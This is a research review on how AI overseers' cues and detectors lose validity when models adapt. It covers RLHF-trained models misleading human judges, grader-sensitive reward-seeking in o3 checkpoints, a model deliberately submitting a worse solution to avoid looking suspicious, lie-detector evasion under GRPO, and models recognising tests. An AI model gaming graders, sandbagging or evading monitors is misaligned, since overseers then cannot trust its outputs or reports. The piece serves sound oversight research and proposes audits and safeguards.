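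*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. A change is an improvement if it raises the true quality, and gaming if it raises only the predicted quality. The paper's example is a company that favours programmers who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the policy encourages applicants to improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions add nothing to an applicant's skill. The correlation between contributions and skill could be the same in both cases.

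A citation that supports its claim probably improves an AI system's answer, because the model has to find a source and make the claim match it, which should remove some errors. A reference that merely exists is much less likely to help, and careful formatting has no obvious effect on whether an answer is true. A model could still game supporting citations to some extent by sticking to trivial claims that are easy to source, or by citing a poor source that contains the same mistake.

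A cue that doesn't cause quality can still encourage improvement if faking it is harder than doing the work. For example, a log of opened files doesn't make a code review good, but an agent that can't alter the log has to open every file to complete it. Opening the files at least puts the agent in a position to find the defects.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause quality. This is a problem for cue-validity feedback because validities are correlations. A team that has measured how well 20 cues predict errors still doesn't know which it can safely reward. To test a cue, the team could have a model revise a batch of outputs until they satisfy it, then have experts check whether the error rate has fallen.

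Suppose the model in the earlier example repairs 18 of the 24 flawed outputs that had the cue, rather than hiding the cue.

| | Outputs flagged | Flawed outputs among those accepted | Correct verdicts using the cue | Correct verdicts accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model adapts | 36 | 16 of 64 (25%) | 72 | 60 |
| The model hides the cue | 18 | 34 of 82 (41%) | 54 | 60 |
| The model repairs the flaws | 18 | 16 of 82 (20%) | 72 | 78 |

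An overseer would flag 18 outputs in either case, and could tell which change had happened only by checking the accepted outputs. Even after real improvement, the overseer would get more verdicts right by accepting everything, because most of the remaining flaws don't show the cue.

### Models trained on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a language model on human approval affects the people who give it. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually collect people's ratings, train a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to score well on those predictions.

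Wen and colleagues tested people on two tasks. In the first, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using ratings from people who had judged similar answers and the other using general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots.

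For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to learn from, so they looked at how participants checked programs. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which trained it on the same cue the overseers used.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
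|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were barely more correct. In the first case, people ended up wrong more often than right. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so people had not become lazier.

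The changes in the outputs closely match what participants had been checking. Many students first looked for code that would fail on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer errors of that kind. Its wrong programs often passed every test a participant wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated structure, so people had to rely more on tests. In question answering, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers, which removed the contradictions that had helped people in Recchia's experiment.

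Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding outputs that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the damage came from rewarding something that only resembled correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can weaken the cues people already use, even if no one designs it to. The participants had no cue training, so we can't infer from the experiment how quickly a model would adapt to overseers who used measured validities. They also had little time, and the models were small and are now old.

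These results don't require a model to represent the people who judge it. By 2026, there was evidence that some models do represent their grader, the process that scores their outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

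A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model version on thousands of invented documents. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and those for the other said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

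The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. The researchers found a similar trend across 14 coding tests for harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, although its strength varied by test.

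They also applied the method to a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This suggests that learning to game one check may make a model more responsive to other checks.

The documents changed how the models behaved, even though they only described what the grader and the leadership preferred and didn't show AI models acting on those preferences. This is the most worrying detail for cue lists, because a published list of what overseers look for is much the same kind of text. Still, each belief took about 4,600 documents to instil, so a single checklist on the web would probably have far less effect. The graders were also automated, and the results apply only to the coding tasks in the tests.

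Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic that is closer to an overseer's situation. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". An overseer who had learned to distrust perfect scores would have had no reason to flag that solution.

### When the cue list becomes public

Some of the best-documented public cues are signs of AI writing. Wikipedia volunteers published a detailed list of them, including generic phrasing, exaggerated importance and a promotional tone. According to Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026), someone then turned the list into an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code that instructs the model to avoid these signs.

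Changes in academic writing fit this pattern but are harder to interpret. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) tracked words in research paper abstracts and found that "delve" and "intricate" became less frequent after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified them as typical of AI text.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) tracks the same kind of words in the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Of 17 published marker words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at double their earlier rate in 2026. Kosch and colleagues conclude that lists of marker words soon go out of date.

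Publicity doesn't always remove a cue, however. "Underscore" was on the same list of markers, and its use kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. Dashes, perhaps the most notorious sign of AI writing, rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history, though that figure comes from a single year. "Delve" may have declined because authors removed the words they had heard about, or because newer models use it less. The counts can't be used to distinguish these explanations or to identify which papers AI helped to write.

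Deliberate adaptation can be very effective. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) found that rewriting lies to suit the judge reduced both human and machine detection to chance.

But people with broad experience may cope better than people with a short list of cues. The frequent users in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* remained accurate when the AI text had been paraphrased or edited to seem human. The researchers picked out five particularly good judges, so most overseers would probably do worse. Such judges may stay accurate because they use many cues, and an edit that removes some of them leaves others. This weakens the case for the one-cue rules described earlier, which are easy to apply but fail completely if the cue disappears.

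### Cues that are hard to fake

The theory and some evidence from training support Liao and Sundar's preference for cues that are hard to fake. In the robot claw experiment, the researchers added visual cues that let people judge depth, so a claw in front of the object no longer looked like one holding it. In Wen's experiment, correctness was the hardest signal to fake, and rewarding it worked. Neither result comes from a test in which overseers learned cues that were easy or hard to fake and a model then adapted to them, and I know of no such test in the literature on overseers' cues.

 

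How hard a cue is to fake also depends on the model. A weak model may be unable to write a convincing but false argument that a stronger model can write easily.

Audits can deter people from faking a cue that is easy to fake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds them to the game between Jury and Contestant. In its example, a loan applicant can invent assets at a cost of 0.2 or honestly earn a credential at a cost of 0.6. Getting the loan is worth 2 more than being caught. If the lender checks 5% of asset claims, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If the lender checks 40%, the expected cost of faking rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

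Any audit rate above 20% would be enough in this case. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best rate is the lowest one that deters faking, even if the lender can afford more audits, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. Similarly, an organisation could keep using agents' claims to have read every file as a cue if it checked enough of them against the logs and penalised the false ones.

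This is theory, and it assumes that applicants know the audit rate and take it into account. A model in training would respond similarly only if the penalties affected its training scores.

### Keeping cue-based verdicts out of training

Another safeguard is to use the cues only to check finished work, not to score outputs for training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens without this separation. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on 5% of it. The detector used a language model's internal activity, not just its words. Simulated raters then labelled the rest of the dataset. The raters preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie, but strongly preferred the truth when the detector caught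 it.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with two methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores, so it can discover what gets past the detector. In DPO, it learns from fixed pairs of answers that it didn't write.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
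| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the models became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model could prevent this even when the detection rate was around 70%. Training on a detector's verdicts can therefore teach a model to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on how good the detector is and how freely the model can explore.

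Overseers who use a cue list also act as detectors, and often not very good ones. The cue in the worked example catches 60% of flawed outputs, which would have been too few in this experiment. The exact threshold comes from one dataset and fairly small models, so it may be quite different for human overseers. Their cues are also in the text, which a model can change more directly than the internal activity the detector used.

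Cundy and Gleave point out that giving raters a deception alarm amounts to training on the detector. By the same reasoning, teaching cues to raters whose scores train a model also trains the model on those cues. Leaving the raters untaught doesn't avoid this, because they will still reward the cues they already trust, as Wen's participants did. A compromise might be to teach these raters checks that are likely to improve the outputs, such as whether the source supports the claim, and to teach cues that merely correlate with errors only to people who review finished work.

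Nobody seems to have tested that compromise with human overseers, though Cundy and Gleave recommend monitoring that plays no part in the labelling. Even this separation could weaken over time, because developers who repeatedly choose the model version with the fewest flags are selecting for outputs that avoid the cues.

Using several different judges helps only partly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that combining several reward models reduces this kind of over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. It also reports that wrongly accepted outputs generally do more damage in training than wrongly rejected ones, especially when they follow a pattern the model can exploit. So the case for suspicious overseers is stronger when their verdicts train a model than when they only decide whether to use a single output.

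### Measuring validities again on audited samples

If a cue might be losing its validity, overseers can check directly by measuring it again on a fresh sample that includes accepted outputs. In the worked example, 41% of accepted outputs are flawed if the model has hidden the cue, and 20% if it has repaired the flaws. An expert who reviews 50 accepted outputs would expect to find about 21 flawed ones in the first case and ten in the second, which is usually a large enough difference to tell the two cases apart.

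The closest test of this safeguard, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), used an AI evaluator. A model's reward depended on the evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get the evaluator to answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. The collapse didn't happen when the evaluator had the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even for 1%.

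That is encouraging, because an organisation might be able to afford expert checks on one output in a hundred. However, the experiment used the known answers directly in the training rewards, rather than to update a cue list for people to use. An overseer who has spent months relying on a cue may be slow to give it up.

An audit is also valid only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is auditing it. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and chose their answers accordingly. Auditors should therefore randomly sample ordinary work that the model has already finished, so that nothing in the task could have indicated which outputs they would check.
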